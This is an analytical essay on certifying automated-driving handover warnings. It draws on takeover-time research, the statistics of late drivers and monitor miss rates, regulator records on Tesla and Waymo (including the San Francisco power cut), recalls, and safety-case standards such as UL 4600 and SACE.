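A car at 130 km/h covers 1.4 kilometres in 40 seconds. Under Regulation 157 the system keeps driving after the demand, so the initial ten-second lag might pass while the system is still driving. But it stops steering once the driver takes over, so the driver has to get through the unsteady period that follows without its help. Not every warning has to come 40 seconds before the exit, because a wide, quiet road leaves room for untidy steering. But a maker whose system hands over just before a narrow lane through road works should test how well people drive there, as well as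 how fast they respond.

### Handovers without a hurry

Gold's drivers faced a blocked lane, but many handovers will happen because a motorway is about to end. In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) therefore measured how long drivers take when nothing forces them to hurry. In a simulator, 26 drivers travelled at 70 mph (113 km/h), once while reading and once while only watching the road. Every 30 to 45 seconds, a voice asked them either to resume control or to switch the automation back on, and they were to comply only when they felt safe.

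The drivers took a median of 4.6 seconds to resume control when they were watching and 6.1 seconds when they were reading. Individual takeovers ranged from about two seconds to nearly 26.

*Transition to Manual* (Eriksson, Banks and Stanton, 2017) repeated the test on two English motorways, without the reading. Twelve drivers used a Tesla with Autopilot while a safety driver sat beside them. Their median takeover time was 3.1 seconds, about 1.5 seconds less than in the simulator, and the slowest takeover took 15.4 seconds. Real danger may have made them faster, and the controls may have helped too. The Tesla drivers could use a stalk, the brake or the steering wheel, while those in the simulator had to find a button on a touch screen. The Tesla drivers had also completed extra training for insurance reasons.

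The researchers report a correlation of 0.97 between road and simulator, and conclude that simulators are valid for this research. But they sorted both lists of times from shortest to longest before correlating them, and two sorted lists with long tails will nearly always correlate strongly. The result shows that the two distributions have a similar shape, but not that a person who is slow in the simulator is also slow on the road.

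### What slows drivers down

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The average of the 520 mean takeover times was 2.7 seconds. They also calculated how much the mean changed when researchers varied one condition within a study:

| Change | Effect on mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 s |
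| Holding a device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand (few studies) | +1.19 s |
| Visual task with the hands free | +0.29 s |
| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone (few studies) | −1.41 s |

The effect in the first row makes it difficult to set a lead time from response times. Drivers who have more time take longer to respond, because they use it to check the mirrors or adjust the seat. In one study with a 60-second countdown, they took almost 20 seconds on average. A response time measured in a five-second emergency therefore can't justify a ten-second warning, and neither can one measured in a test without a deadline. The maker has to test the warning with the lead time and signals it will have in the car.

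The table also suggests that what drivers are holding matters more than whether they are looking away. Zhang and colleagues recommend banning handheld devices if handovers can be urgent. A film on the car's screen is easier to interrupt, because the car can switch it off.

Sleepy drivers are a bigger gap in the evidence. Closing one's eyes for an experiment isn't the same as falling asleep, and Zhang and colleagues left drowsiness out of their analysis because studies often didn't document it. They cite a driver asleep at the wheel as an example of the extreme cases that may cause accidents. No reasonable lead time is long enough for such a driver, so the certificate also has to include evidence that the car detects when the driver isn't available.

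*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* argues against fixed lead times. The studies it tabulates recommend from five to 15 seconds. One, by Körber and co-authors, found that young drivers with no other task took 2.6 seconds to take over in light traffic and 3.5 in dense traffic. The review proposes that the car predict the driver's takeover time and add a buffer. Judging from the recommended lead times, the buffer would average six seconds, more than twice the takeover time. This is sensible, but an inspector would then have to check the prediction too. A camera that tracks the driver's eyes can also fail in poor light or when something blocks its view.

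### How many drivers would be late

The average takeover time is the wrong figure for setting T, because a warning timed for the average driver comes too late for many others. In Eriksson and Stanton's experiment, every driver who was reading took at least 3.2 seconds to take over, longer than the 2.7-second average in the meta-analysis.

Eriksson's thesis, *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*, gives enough detail about the same experiment to estimate how many takeovers would be late. Takeover times cluster at a few seconds and have a long tail of slow responses. A common way to describe such data is a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times follow a normal curve. If m is the median and q the interquartile range, which contains the middle half of the times, the spread σ of the logarithms satisfies

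q = 2m × sinh(0.6745σ)

and the share of takeovers that take longer than t seconds is

1 − Φ(ln(t/m) / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For reading drivers, m is 6.06 seconds and q is 2.39 seconds, which gives σ = 0.29. At ten seconds, ln(10/6.06)/0.29 is 1.72, so 4.3% of takeovers would be late. The same calculation for the other tests gives:

| Test | Late at 5 s | Late at 10 s | Late at 15 s | Slowest takeover |
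|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator, reading | 75% | 4.3% | 0.09% | 21.0 s |
| Simulator, watching | 37% | 0.15% | 0.0003% | 25.8 s |
| Motorway, watching | 4% | 0.001% | Almost none | 15.4 s |

A warning set at the mean for reading drivers, about 6.3 seconds, would be too late for 44% of their takeovers.

The last column shows that the curve is unreliable far from the middle. All three tests had at least one takeover longer than 15 seconds, although according to the curve that is nearly impossible for the drivers who were watching. Drivers who were reading made about 312 takeovers, so a single one over 15 seconds is 0.3% of them, more than three times the curve's estimate.

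Other evidence suggests a wider spread. In 14 studies that reported both figures, Zhang and colleagues found the mean takeover time was about 12% higher than the median. A log-normal distribution with that ratio has a σ of 0.48. If reading drivers had this spread and the same median, 15% of their takeovers would be late with a ten-second warning and 3% with a 15-second warning.

If drivers are reading and haven't been told to hurry, between 4% and 15% of takeovers would probably miss a ten-second limit. An urgent, escalating warning should lower this share. But these drivers had just had a lot of practice, and they were interrupted every 30 to 45 seconds, which gave them little chance to become absorbed in the magazine. The share might be higher for drivers with less practice or longer to read.

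### Ten seconds and the automatic stop

A late driver has the same effect as a late warning, because in both cases nobody is ready at the exit. If the monitor's miss rate is e and a share L of drivers are late despite a timely warning, the total share of exits without a ready driver is

e + (1 − e) × L.

With L at 4.3% and e at 1%, the total is 5.3%. Improving the monitor tenfold, so that e is 0.1%, only reduces the total to 4.4%. A maker in this position would do better to work on the lead time, or on what drivers are allowed to do while the car is driving.

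Defenders of the ten-second rule can reply that Regulation 157 doesn't rely on the driver, because the car stops by itself if nobody responds. This is a good answer for planned events, where a driver who responds late causes an unnecessary stop but the car doesn't leave its operating envelope.

Those stops carry their own risk. If 10,000 cars each hand over once a day to someone who is reading, and 4.3% of those drivers take over late, there will be about 430 automatic stops a day, some of them in a motorway lane. Giving drivers 15 seconds would reduce this to perhaps 30, but at 130 km/h the car would have to identify the boundary 181 metres earlier.

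The reply is weaker for unplanned events, where the automatic stop may begin too late. The stop also doesn't help when a driver responds in time but drives badly. If a driver at 130 km/h takes the wheel nine seconds after the demand, this cancels the stop and leaves 5.5 seconds before the motorway ends. That is only slightly longer than Gold's shorter warning, which left several drivers overwhelmed.

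Ten seconds is therefore defensible as the time a car waits before it acts on its own, but much harder to defend as the time after which drivers are ready. Eriksson, Banks and Stanton recommend designing for everyone from the 5th to the 95th percentile instead of the average. By the log-normal estimate, the 95th percentile takeover time for drivers who are reading is 9.8 seconds, so the rule happens to meet this recommendation. But about one takeover in 20 would still take longer than ten seconds, which is a lot for a safety function.

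### Warnings that are too early or too frequent

Drivers can mistake an early takeover request for a false alarm and may decide not to respond, according to Huang and Pitts, cited in the review *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*. The review infers from the studies as a whole that outcomes improve as the lead time grows beyond the takeover time, then get worse when it becomes unnecessarily long. It doesn't identify the lead time at which they start to get worse, and the studies' findings differ. One found seven seconds too long at 80 km/h, while another found that older people preferred 45 seconds to 15. The findings probably differ because the second study asked what people found comfortable.

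How drivers respond to needless warnings is a separate question. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers were a second faster at their second takeover than at their first, but this doesn't mean frequent warnings are good practice, because dealing with a hazard is different from being interrupted for nothing. Eriksson and Stanton's drivers got about a dozen requests per drive with no hazard behind any of them and kept complying, but they were in an experiment and had been instructed to comply. Someone alone in their own car would not have that reason to comply after a month of needless requests.

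Even a small loss of trust would cancel the benefit of an earlier warning. Suppose that moving the warning from 10 to 15 seconds before the exit reduces the share of late takeovers from 4.3% to 0.3%, but causes more false alarms. If the false alarms lead drivers to ignore more than about 4% of true warnings, the change makes things worse. The car in the earlier example gave 36 false alarms for every true warning, and its drivers would be very unlikely to still take 96% of its true warnings seriously. A certificate should therefore include a test in which drivers experience the monitor's actual false alarm rate for weeks before their response to a true warning is measured.

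A warning in stages could ease this conflict. *Partially Automated Driving as a Fallback Level of High Automation*, by Gold, Damböck and colleagues, studies a milder request, in which the car keeps driving and the driver only has to monitor it. It compares monitoring alone with monitoring with hands on the wheel. A car could make such a request 20 seconds before possible fog, and demand a takeover only if the fog is still likely ten seconds later. If the first request gets drivers who were reading to monitor the car, the estimated share of late takeovers with ten seconds' warning falls from 4.3% to 0.15%. A false alarm at the first stage takes only a few seconds of the driver's attention, so more of them are acceptable. But a driver who learns from false alarms to ignore the first request gains nothing from it.

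These times don't apply to remote operators, because everyone in the experiments was sitting in the vehicle. A remote operator can't feel the vehicle move, sees the video after a delay, and may be busy with another vehicle. A manufacturer that relies on remote operators has to measure their takeover times separately, or have the vehicle stop before requesting help.

### What simulators leave out

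Simulator studies probably make drivers look faster than they are in some ways and slower in others. Participants know the researchers want to observe something, and the practice drive often shows them what a takeover request looks like. Zhang and colleagues found that being able to anticipate the request shortened takeovers by about half a second. Sessions are also short, and although Gold's drivers had been told the system was flawless, 14 minutes of automated driving can't produce the confidence that comes from a year without a problem.

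Missing responses distort the averages further. If a participant doesn't react before the simulated crash, there is no takeover time to record, so the mean excludes the slowest people, who matter most for certification.

The absence of danger has the opposite effect, since a driver who can't get hurt has less reason to hurry. Only five of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis used a real car. Records from real prototypes show much faster takeovers. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* calculates an average of 1.1 seconds from 1,143 cases at four manufacturers, and Google reported 0.84 seconds for its professional test drivers. But test drivers are paid to watch the road, so these figures hardly apply to a driver who is reading a magazine.

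Zhang and colleagues say their analysis isn't suitable for deciding which lead time is safe. A maker could come closer to deciding that with a trial designed for it, run on a closed track with ordinary customers who have used the system for months and don't know when they will have to take over. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of drivers need more than ten seconds, the maker would have to test 299 drivers and find that none did. Eriksson and Stanton recorded about that many takeovers by drivers who had been reading, but from only 26 people.

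## The record of deployed systems

If 10,000 cars each hand control back to the driver once a day, there will be 70,000 takeovers a week, more than 15 times the number of people in the 129 experiments that Zhang and colleagues combined. The drivers are ordinary owners on real roads, and nobody has told them that a warning is coming. Data from these cars could therefore answer questions that simulator experiments have not.

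Measuring how well a warning works in the field requires the times of the warning, the exit from the operating envelope and the takeover, along with a record of exits that had no warning. Public records contain hardly any of this because regulators designed them to count interventions and crashes.

### California's disengagement reports

Companies that tested automated vehicles in California used to report disengagements to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). According to the DMV, they had to report any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary and routine interventions. The totals therefore depended heavily on the test drivers' judgement and the companies' instructions to them.

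Suppose two companies test identical software over the same distance, and in each test it meets 20 situations it can't handle. One company tells its drivers to take over only when they have to, and reports 20 disengagements. The other also tells its drivers to take over near schools, road works and groups of cyclists, which adds 400 disengagements and makes its rate 21 times as high. A company that tests on quiet suburban roads will also look better than one that tests downtown.

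The disengagement count is even less useful for judging warnings. A company reports one disengagement whether the car warns of fog ten seconds ahead and the driver takes over, or the car gives no warning and the driver notices the fog just in time. If neither the car nor the driver reacts and they get through by luck, it reports none. Takeover times, such as the 1.1-second average for professional test drivers, measure how quickly drivers responded but not how much time the alert had left them.

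California approved new rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The DMV replaced disengagement reports because companies were over-reporting routine deactivations. Companies must now report a test driver's takeover only if the driver was responding to a system failure, meaning a malfunction or degradation that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. Depending on the permit, they must also report immobilised vehicles, collisions, mileage and traffic violations, according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech.

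The narrower definition excludes many routine takeovers, but it may also exclude the envelope exits that matter most here. Fog can reduce the range of a camera that is working perfectly. One company might call this a degradation and report the takeover, while another might decide that nothing had failed. Similarly, when a driver brakes for a lorry that the car never detected, someone at the company has to decide afterwards whether a system failure was the reason. The old reports included such takeovers, although they were hard to find among hundreds of routine ones.

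### The federal crash reports

NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance. These reports have helped start investigations, including the one into Tesla crashes in reduced visibility, but they don't appear to include the times of any warnings. Seven of the nine crashes in that investigation were reported under the order, yet NHTSA still had to ask Tesla for the number and type of visibility alerts each car gave during the drive, and how long before the crash the last one came.

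Reports can also arrive late. According to NHTSA, one of the nine crashes killed someone on 28 November 2023, and Tesla submitted its report seven months later, on 27 June 2024.

The time window affects which handovers an investigation counts. The Tesla investigation includes a crash if the software was engaged at any point in the 15 seconds before it. That would include a crash in which the driver takes over at the last moment, but exclude one in which the driver takes over and loses control 25 seconds later. In Merat's simulator experiment, many drivers' steering still hadn't settled by then.

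### Cars that let the driver look away

Few production cars have allowed the driver to stop watching the road. Honda leased 100 Legend saloons in Japan from 2021 with a system for motorway traffic jams. Mercedes-Benz began selling Drive Pilot in Germany in 2022, approved under UN Regulation No. 157 and limited to 60 km/h, and later raised the limit to 95 km/h. BMW followed in 2024 with Personal Pilot L3, also limited to 60 km/h. Drive Pilot works only on suitable motorways and asks the driver to take over for reasons such as bad weather, road works or an approaching emergency vehicle.

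These cars are supposed to hand over control in time, so their records would be the most relevant. But a raw count of successful handovers would be misleading, because a traffic-jam system usually has to hand over when the jam clears. The car can detect that traffic is speeding up, and a driver who responds late only holds up the cars behind.

These easy handovers could hide a high miss rate for sudden bad weather. A manufacturer would therefore have to publish its handovers by cause, with the lead time of each and the number that ended in an automatic stop. It would also have to search its recordings for exits the monitor missed, for example by comparing the recordings with weather data.

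The small size of the fleets also limits the evidence. If Honda's 100 cars each spent an hour a week in automated mode, they would drive 5,200 hours a year in that mode. At one weather exit per 100 hours, that would give 52 cases a year. Showing with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 5% would take 59 cases without a miss.

### Supervised systems and a boundary on the map

Manufacturers of driver assistance systems don't promise a warning before the system leaves its operating envelope, since the driver has to watch the road at all times. If the car gives no warning, the manufacturer can reply that the driver was responsible for noticing the danger.

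In a fatal crash near Williston, Florida, in 2016, a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, drove into the side of a lorry that was crossing the highway. Tesla had designed Autopilot for roads without crossing traffic, but drivers could switch it on elsewhere. In its 2017 report on the crash, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, recommended that manufacturers limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for. A similar crash with a crossing lorry killed a Tesla driver in Delray Beach, Florida, in 2019.

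The road type was on the map, unlike fog and dust, which are hard to predict, so a car could have warned of this boundary well ahead or refused to switch the system on. Omitting the warning was a design choice, which better sensors wouldn't have fixed.

Some people also stop paying attention while using systems that require supervision. CNA's *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers* covers a congressman's letter about 43 videos, 17 of them from 2026, that appear to show people asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas. In October 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, and hit a patrol car. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with "Full Self-Driving" (FSD) engaged, but they hadn't confirmed that the software was active, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*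 (2026). Even a good visibility warning is unlikely to help a sleeping driver in time, so these cases are more relevant to driver monitoring than to the warning.

### Tesla's warning in glare, fog and dust

NHTSA treats the warning as important even when a driver is supervising. It is investigating an alleged failure of FSD "to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately". The investigation began in October 2024 and covered about 2.4 million vehicles. When NHTSA moved it to the engineering-analysis stage in March 2026, the number rose to 3,203,754 (NHTSA, 2026). The agency has not yet ruled that the warning is defective.

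Tesla began switching from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021, when it also introduced a detector for degraded cameras. The nine crashes include one death and one reported injury. In further crashes that NHTSA found in Tesla's answers, the software had lost track of the vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

A missed detection makes the warning harder to produce, because the driving software can't distinguish a road with an undetected lorry on it from an empty road. A monitor that checks only the detected objects will find no sign of trouble, so it has to assess the quality of the picture separately.

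Tesla started work on an update to the detector on 28 June 2024, the day after it submitted the late report of the fatal crash. In March 2026, NHTSA did not know when the update had reached customers or which cars had it. Tesla had told investors that a technique called "direct photon counting" eliminated degradation from glare, and NHTSA has asked for the tests behind the claim.

NHTSA also asked Tesla why a 2024 update turned the "FSD Degraded" message from red to yellow and removed its chime, and what evidence supported the change. Tesla may have had a good reason, such as that the chime sounded too often. In Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis, a sound or vibration saved 1.41 seconds, in which a car at 100 km/h travels 39 metres. NHTSA separately asked how Tesla had reduced false detections of poor visibility and whether this had led to more missed detections.

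The agency also wants counts of the degraded conditions that two versions of the detector caught and missed, and of the false alarms they raised. These would be the most informative figures yet for a warning in mass use. However, they would be based on Tesla's own labelled examples, and a detection half a second before a crash could still count as a hit. Tesla can ask NHTSA to keep its answers confidential.

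Most of Tesla's answers to NHTSA's information request were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the questions, including those about the timing of alerts in each crash and the work on false detections.

Tesla's public statements make the operating envelope harder to determine. NHTSA's letter quotes a post in which Elon Musk, the chief executive, claimed that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", in reply to someone who had written that the software struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight. If a company claims that its system has no limits, an inspector has no declared boundary to test the warning against.

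NHTSA is separately investigating traffic violations by cars using FSD. According to Newsday, many drivers in that investigation reported that the car gave no warning before it behaved erratically. Drivers may misremember or try to avoid blame, so the cars' logs would be better evidence.

### A power cut in San Francisco

Driverless taxis have nobody on board to warn, so when a Waymo taxi is unsure what to do, it can ask a remote assistant for confirmation and wait for the answer. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, which tested this arrangement.

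Waymo had planned for dark traffic lights. Its cars treat them as four-way stops, where drivers take turns, but sometimes ask for confirmation before crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The requests came in faster than staff could answer them, however, and cars waited in traffic. The following timeline combines Waymo's account with the city's:

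| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | First cars detect dark signals |
| 14:20 | Firefighters arriving at the substation find a Waymo car in their way |
| About 15:00 | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own depots have lost power |
| About 17:00 | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal |
| 17:28 | Emergency staff ask Waymo to move a car that is blocking an ambulance |
| About 17:55 | Waymo suspends its taxi service |
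| 18:00–20:00 | The city receives the most reports of obstructing vehicles |

Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates its taxi service, that 829 of its cars had operated in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which the car couldn't proceed without outside help. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest, staff had to retrieve it.

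Some stops did not happen at dark signals, and some were due to ordinary traffic. Waymo also pointed out that only an expert review of each stop could establish whether the car had needed help. An assistant's answer, like a driver's takeover, hides whether the car could have managed without it.

The city's account is less favourable. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports 42 incidents with automated vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent over two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. The blocked ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved, while the city had records of at least four incidents in which they had moved automated vehicles. The city says its staff were too busy to document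 everything.

Figures from second-hand accounts can be unreliable. In a summary, the county transportation authority (SFCTA) reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, almost twice as many as Waymo reports having in the area, so it probably counted stops as cars. Its figure of at least 63 manual retrievals is consistent with Waymo's percentage.

As far as the published record shows, the cars often detected their own uncertainty and sent requests for help, as Waymo had intended. The fallback failed because too few people were available to respond. Philip Koopman, an expert on automated vehicle safety, called this an "operational management failure" in Fortune (2025) and argued that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began to have trouble.

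### When many cars need help at once

A calculation that treats the cars as independent would have missed this failure. Suppose each of 800 cars needs help 1% of the time, so that on average eight need it at any moment. If they need it independently, more than 20 will need it at once only about one time in 10,000, so 20 assistants seem enough. But if a power cut raises the share to 10%, 80 cars need help at once.

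Queues grow quickly once requests exceed what staff can answer. If 20 assistants can each answer two requests a minute, they can handle 40. When 45 arrive each minute, the backlog grows by five a minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting and a new request waits nearly four minutes for an answer, although demand exceeds capacity by only an eighth. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, noted that some of the stopped robotaxis in San Francisco were also blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order.

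Waymo had listed dark traffic signals as a condition, and its procedure had worked in smaller power cuts. It apparently hadn't prepared for hundreds of cars meeting dark signals on the same evening. An ODD written for one car would not capture this, because the car could handle each intersection. A fleet also needs a limit on how many vehicles may depend on the same assistants at once.

Private cars that issue a transition demand face a related problem. Suppose 500 automated cars reach the same fog bank within an hour while their drivers are reading. If 4.3% of the drivers take over late, as the estimate from Eriksson and Stanton's experiment suggests, about 21 cars will begin to stop by themselves on a motorway in poor visibility. A stop that is acceptable for one car could endanger the traffic behind when 20 others also stop.

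A fleet has one advantage over a single car: the first vehicles to meet a problem can warn the others. Dark signals appeared around noon, five hours before the backlog. Waymo now has an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals and can mark a whole region as having no power. These measures could give useful notice, but it has to come early enough to complete the fallback. The city received most of its reports after Waymo had suspended service, since ending new rides doesn't clear the streets. If clearing them takes two hours, the company needs to decide two hours before the cars become a serious obstruction.

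Waymo also plans to let cars cross dark signals "more decisively" when they have information about a power cut, which should reduce unnecessary requests for confirmation. But some requests may have prevented a bad decision. The total of 7,000 crossings can't show how many, because it combines cars that crossed unaided with cars that waited for confirmation.

### Water and road works

Two Waymo recalls concern cars that had to handle leaving their operating envelope without asking anyone for help. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), all 3,791 vehicles with the affected driverless software might slow for such water on faster roads but not stop.

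The monitor worked in this case, at least in that the car detected a possible danger, but the wrong decision followed. At 64 km/h, a car that brakes at 4 m/s² stops in 40 metres, so a warning from further away would have left enough room for an automatic stop. A test that scored only detection would have counted the encounter as a success.

On the same day, Waymo removed conditions with a high risk of flooding from the system's approved scope, using weather controls and changes to its maps. The company now keeps cars away from certain roads at certain times. This lets it act on a forecast hours ahead rather than rely on a car's camera, which might detect deep water too late. However, cars will also avoid roads that turn out to be dry. Waymo was still developing a final remedy when it filed its report in May.

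The second recall involves motorway construction zones. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) explains that a car might enter one and drive through it at speed. Sometimes it failed to recognise the zone, and sometimes it gave too much priority to avoiding another hazard. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) lists 3,871 vehicles.

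These two causes require different fixes. A better monitor would help a car that doesn't recognise the cones, but not one that recognises them and drives in anyway. Road works are also among the first conditions an engineer would list for a motorway, so a system can mishandle a condition even when it appears in the specification.

### The warnings nobody publishes

Investigations and recalls are a biased sample, because authorities open them when something has gone wrong. When a car warns of fog in good time, there is no crash to investigate and no recall report. These cases therefore don't show that most warnings fail.

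Nor does a small number of crashes show that warnings usually work. The expected number of crashes after a missed warning is

exits × miss rate × chance that a miss leads to a crash.

Suppose one miss in 100 ends in a crash. Nine crashes could then come from 90,000 exits with a miss rate of 1%, or from 1,800 exits with a miss rate of 50%. Tesla's monthly mileage, which NHTSA has requested, would help to estimate the risk per mile but wouldn't show which of these is closer to the truth. That would require knowing how often the cars met fog, dust or blinding glare, including the times when nothing happened.

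Companies also influence which failures become public. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo gave regulators neither the number of stalled cars nor a timeline at a hearing in January 2026. Waymo claimed that its stoppage data was confidential, then released the totals three weeks later. San Francisco still couldn't get the location and duration of each stop, so it couldn't check which stops had blocked a fire station or a bus route.

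Some secrecy is reasonable because detailed logs can reveal passengers' movements and a company's engineering. But a company could publish its warnings by type of exit, with the lead times and the results of a search for missed warnings, without identifying anyone. An independent reviewer could check a random sample of drives against the recordings and local weather data. The sample would have to include uneventful drives, because most of the missed warnings would be in those.

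## Combining the evidence into a certificate

A certificate for a warning must draw on evidence that different people gathered for different purposes, including a written ODD, a monitor's results on recordings, drivers' takeover times and the records of cars in use. A safety case combines this evidence into one argument. The example here is the motorway car from the first section, which leaves its operating envelope about once in 100 hours, sometimes because of fog.

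The American standard UL 4600 covers safety cases for vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. Its third edition added lorries, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* explains that the standard gives criteria for judging a safety case but doesn't prescribe its form. A clause that GlobalSpec reproduces describes the requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient. ISO 21448, a full international standard since 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the system isn't good enough for the situation, such as when a working camera can't see clearly in fog.

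*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, by Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues at the University of York (2026), gives the most specific help with exits. It devotes a stage to operation outside the specified conditions. A developer has to show that the system detects when it is leaving those conditions, has a strategy for staying safe outside them, and crosses the boundary safely.

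### Five claims

For the motorway car, this becomes a chain of five claims:

| Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| The maker has defined the exits | The written ODD, and tests of the car at its limits |
| The monitor detects them | Miss and false alarm rates on exits the maker didn't use for tuning |
| The lead time suffices | Trials with ordinary drivers and the real warning |
| The fallback works | Tests of late takeovers and automatic stops |
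| All this stays true in service | Logs, reviews of uneventful drives, and new tests after updates |

The maker can test a visibility limit for fog directly. Showing that the whole ODD lies inside the operating envelope is much harder, because fog can combine with darkness, spray or a dirty lens. *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems* warns that defining the operating context completely could be intractable in a complex open world.

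For the second claim, Hawkins and colleagues ask the developer to examine the system as it approaches the boundary from inside, crosses it, approaches it from outside and re-enters. In each case the monitor may respond too early or too late, give the wrong output, or hold an output for too short or too long. In patchy fog, a monitor could switch between "inside" and "outside" every few seconds, so Hawkins and colleagues suggest treating the system as outside for a minimum period. They also allow the monitor to use a simpler boundary with a margin. A drone that can fly in winds of up to 15 km/h, with gusts of 20 km/h, might treat 12 km/h as its limit. A car might use its wiper sensor to detect when rain is too heavy, provided that the wipers switch to rapid at a lower rain intensity than the maximum the ODD permits.

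The weak point of this claim is the record of what the monitor should have done. Salako and Muhammad (2026) describe how to build this record in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*. After each intervention, an analyst has to reconstruct how the drive would have continued without it, and that reconstruction depends on a model.

In their invented log, a monitor makes 50,000 checks in one type of driving, with two false alarms and two misses. The overall error rate is 0.008%, but if only 100 of those checks came before a real exit, the miss rate is 2%. A log that recorded only "four errors" wouldn't show how many were misses. Salako and Muhammad found that data with too little detail can support dangerously optimistic claims even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously.

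The third claim is weakest for the drivers who are slowest to respond, such as people who have used the car for a year and stopped expecting warnings. A milder first notice might help them. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in autumn 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road-safety group proposed changes to UN Regulation 185 under which a notice to get ready would not count as the start of the handover.

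The fallback has to work just outside the envelope, where the maker knows least about the car. The fog that triggers the handover also hampers the cameras that have to find the hard shoulder. Hawkins and colleagues admit that developers can analyse only the features of the outside environment they can imagine. The same group of countries proposed that the car give up control gradually and take it back if the driver isn't controlling it safely. That would help if a driver grabs the wheel after nine seconds and steers badly, as long as the car can still drive itself.

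SACE covers single systems before deployment, so it doesn't cover queues for remote help, which stranded Waymo's cars in San Francisco, or any of the fifth claim.

Confidence in a chain of claims also falls with each claim added. If an assessor is 95% sure of each of the five claims, the probability that all of them hold could be as low as 75%. To be 95% sure of the whole certificate in the worst case, the assessor has to be 99% sure of each claim.

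### The risk budget

The required miss rate e depends on how much harm is acceptable. Suppose that the authority accepts one injury in 10 million hours of driving, and that 1% of missed exits lead to one. With one exit per 100 hours, the rate of harm per hour is

0.01 × e × 0.01

and it has to stay at or below 10⁻⁷. So e can be at most 0.001, or one miss in 1,000 exits.

The 1% is a guess. If 5% of misses lead to an injury, e has to be at most one in 5,000. On the choice of target, Hawkins and colleagues point out that the people who judge a risk acceptable are often engineers at the manufacturer, while passengers and other road users bear the risk. They want the developer to document and communicate the basis for the judgement.

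This budget also has to cover late drivers. In the earlier estimate, 4.3% of drivers who had been reading would miss a ten-second deadline. If the automatic stop never worked in fog, these drivers alone would use up the budget 43 times over. If the stop fails with probability q, and such a failure is as dangerous as a missed warning, the condition is roughly

e + 0.043 × q ≤ 0.001

If we split the budget equally, as engineers do among threats in satellite navigation, then e = 0.05% and q = 1.2%. The stop then has to work in almost 99% of cases where a driver is late. The calculations below instead give the monitor the full 0.1%, which favors the maker.

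### How many exits a test needs

If a monitor misses a share e of exits, and the exits are independent, the probability that it misses none of n exits is (1 − e)ⁿ. The test should be long enough that a monitor at the limit would get through it without a miss at most 5% of the time, which requires

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − e)

| Miss rate to rule out | Exits without a miss | Hours at one exit per 100 hours |
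|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 5,900 |
| 1% | 299 | 29,900 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 299,500 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 3 million |

A thousand cars that each drive an hour a day would need 300 days to accumulate 2,995 exits from the operating envelope. In practice they would need longer, because 20 cars entering the same fog bank provide little more evidence than one.

This is "classical" confidence, which means that a monitor with a miss rate above the limit would probably have failed the test. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* stresses that it doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the miss rate is below the limit.

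Even a monitor that meets the limit can fail a test that allows no misses in 2,995 exits. A monitor with a miss rate of 0.05%, half the 0.1% limit, passes only 22% of the time, and one with a miss rate of 0.01% still fails about one time in four. To have a good chance of passing, a maker therefore needs a monitor far better than the claim it wants to prove.

If the monitor misses one exit out of 2,995, the test supports a miss rate of 0.16% instead of 0.1%. To support 0.1% with one miss, the maker needs 4,742 exits in total, which takes about 175,000 more hours. The maker also has to plan for this in advance. Stopping at 2,995 exits if there are no misses, but continuing to 4,742 if there is one, gives a monitor with a true miss rate of 0.1% two chances to pass and raises its probability of passing from 5% to 7.6%.

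### Staged and simulated exits

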